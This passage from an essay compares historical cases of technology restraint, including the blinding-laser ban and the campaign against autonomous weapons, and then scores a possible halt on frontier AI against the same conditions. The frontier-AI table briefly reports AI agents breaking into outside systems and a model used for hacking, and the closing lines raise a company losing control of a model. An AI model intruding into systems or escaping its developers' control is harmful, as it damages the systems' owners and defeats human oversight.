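By the 1980s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and lasers could also permanently blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland began seeking a ban on blinding weapons in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross took up the cause in 1989 and held four expert meetings, where doctors and lawyers explained what permanent blindness would do to soldiers. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, describe how the United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for it. In October 1995 governments adopted the ban as part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on inhumane weapons, before any army had used such lasers widely.

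The ban on blinding lasers covers only weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use laser range-finders and "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think this narrow scope helped the ban succeed. The political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that blinding lasers had considerable military utility, so governments weren't simply giving up something useless. Both can be right, because dazzlers provide much of the same advantage. The ban may therefore have succeeded more because armies had a substitute than because the banned weapon had little value.

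Opponents of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, took the laser ban as a model. *Precedent for Preemption* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2015) made the comparison explicitly. According to Human Rights Watch, a co-founder, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in 2013, and formal talks under the CCW followed in 2017. By 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, so it was much larger than the effort against lasers.

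The campaign to ban autonomous weapons faced a harder problem because, as Rosert and Sauer explain, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, so there is no clear category to ban. A drone that picks its own targets can look the same as one under remote control. It causes no distinctive injury, and its use may even be legal under the laws of war. It also has military advantages, since it reacts faster than a human operator and keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Rosert and Sauer recommended asking governments to guarantee human control over weapons instead of banning a category.

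There is still no binding ban on autonomous weapons. More than 120 countries support negotiating a treaty, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks, with Russia against. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the target for a treaty. The expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was due to report to a review conference in November 2026, but the convention works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. Armies have also seen in Ukraine how useful AI-assisted drones can be.

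The campaign could leave the CCW, as opponents of landmines did. They won a separate treaty in 1997, but China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations. Governments can also come to value a weapon again long after giving it up. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

### Twelve cases compared

The table shows whether each condition held at the time of the main decision. "Yes" means that a condition mostly held, and "?" marks an uncertain or disputed entry. The first nine cases ended in some restraint, and the last three did not.

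| Case | Early stage | Few producers | Substitute | Low military value | Visible harm | Allies in power | Clear demand | Can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GM crops in Europe | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | No | ? | Yes | ? |
| CFCs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
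| Blinding lasers | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | ? |
| SCoPEx | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No | ? | Yes | Yes |
| SPICE | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Missile treaty of 1987 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swedish atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | ? | No | ? |
| Soviet germ weapons | No | ? | Yes | ? | ? | No | Yes | No |
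| Autonomous weapons | ? | No | ? | No | No | ? | No | No |

An early stage of development and visible harm seem to be helpful but not necessary, because some efforts succeeded without them. The missile treaty shows that governments will sometimes limit weapons they value, but only two governments had to agree, and both kept other nuclear missiles.

Five conditions were never clearly absent from a success: few producers, a substitute, allies, a clear demand and a way to check compliance. They are the best candidates for necessary conditions, but none was enough alone. For example, the ban on biological weapons made a very clear demand, but the Soviet government secretly violated it.

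A dozen cases can't show much more than this. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, and the table covers at most 12 of them. Suppose a condition has no influence at all and happens to hold in three-quarters of all cases. The chance that it holds in all nine successes is 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%. With eight such conditions, independent of one another, the chance that at least one looks necessary is

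1 − (1 − 0.075)⁸ ≈ 46%.

All three failures involve weapons, so the table can't distinguish the effect of military value from that of the difficulty of inspecting secret programmes. The cases also weren't chosen at random, and neither were the protests in Harrison's list.

Hindsight can also distort the scores, especially those for military value. In a fairer test, researchers would score each case from documents written before the decision, without knowing how it ended.

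Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why rivals need to check compliance, which strengthens the case for it beyond the evidence in the table. Checking matters less when one institution can decide alone, as the Swedish Space Corporation could.

### How frontier AI scores

The next table applies the same conditions to a halt or strict limit on frontier AI.

| Condition | 2023 | Late 2026 | Main reason for the current score |
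|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | ? | No | Nobody has built superintelligence, but many investors and customers depend on the models leading towards it |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | A handful of companies train frontier models, on chips from a few factories |
| Substitute | No | ? | Existing models can do much more than in 2023, but a rival could sell better ones |
| Low military value | No | No | Mythos showed how useful a model could be for hacking |
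| Visible harm | No | ? | AI agents broke into outside systems, mostly with little visible damage |
| Allies in power | No | ? | Some members of Congress support strict limits, but the president opposes slowing down |
| Clear demand | ? | No | Campaigners variously ask for a ban, a pause, testing or licences |
| Can be checked | ? | ? | Inspectors could count large data centres but not follow research |

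Since 2023, the scores for substitutes, visible harm and allies have improved. Two other scores have worsened, because the early stage has passed and campaigners now make more demands. The end of the early stage may be the most lasting change. Barnett classes society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but thinks governments could still reverse the political influence of AI companies.

Campaigners could agree on a slogan such as "no superintelligence", but a treaty needs more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes an article on research that separates forbidden work from permitted work and lets officials revise the definitions as the technology changes. Scharre and Lamberth warn that drafters can rarely predict the details of a new technology, so early bans last better when they focus on a weapon's purpose, as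 the ban on blinding lasers does. But purpose is a poor test for AI, because a company might build a dangerous model while intending only to sell a better coding tool.

The strongest objection to all of this is that AI doesn't belong in the table.

1. Nobody in the successful cases gave up a technology with both enormous commercial value and enormous military value.
2. Frontier AI has both.
3. So the successes are no guide to whether governments will restrain it.

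The first premise is true of these nine cases. GM crops and CFCs made money but had little military use, while the missiles covered by the 1987 treaty had no civilian market. The second is hard to dispute. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the United States as publicly committed to winning the race. Maas also concedes that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a single owner and a long period of development without products to sell. In 2022 he listed public aversion as another missing feature, but most Americans now think AI is developing too fast.

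The conclusion goes too far, though. Hatz argues that an imperfect comparison can still be useful, because we learn something by finding out why a policy won't transfer. A system's military value also depends on how likely officials think they are to lose control of it. Most governments that considered nuclear weapons eventually gave them up, although the strongest powers, which matter most for AI, did not.

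The objection is more persuasive against a general halt than against narrow limits. Scharre and Lamberth think governments probably can't ban all military AI but might agree to restrict particular uses. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) calls traditional arms control ill-suited to very advanced AI and suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* recommends controlling the most dangerous uses instead of trying to stop AI.

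Narrow limits would be easier to agree on, but they might not address the danger that most worries the campaigners. For example, a treaty that kept AI away from nuclear launch decisions would not prevent a company from losing control of a model during training.
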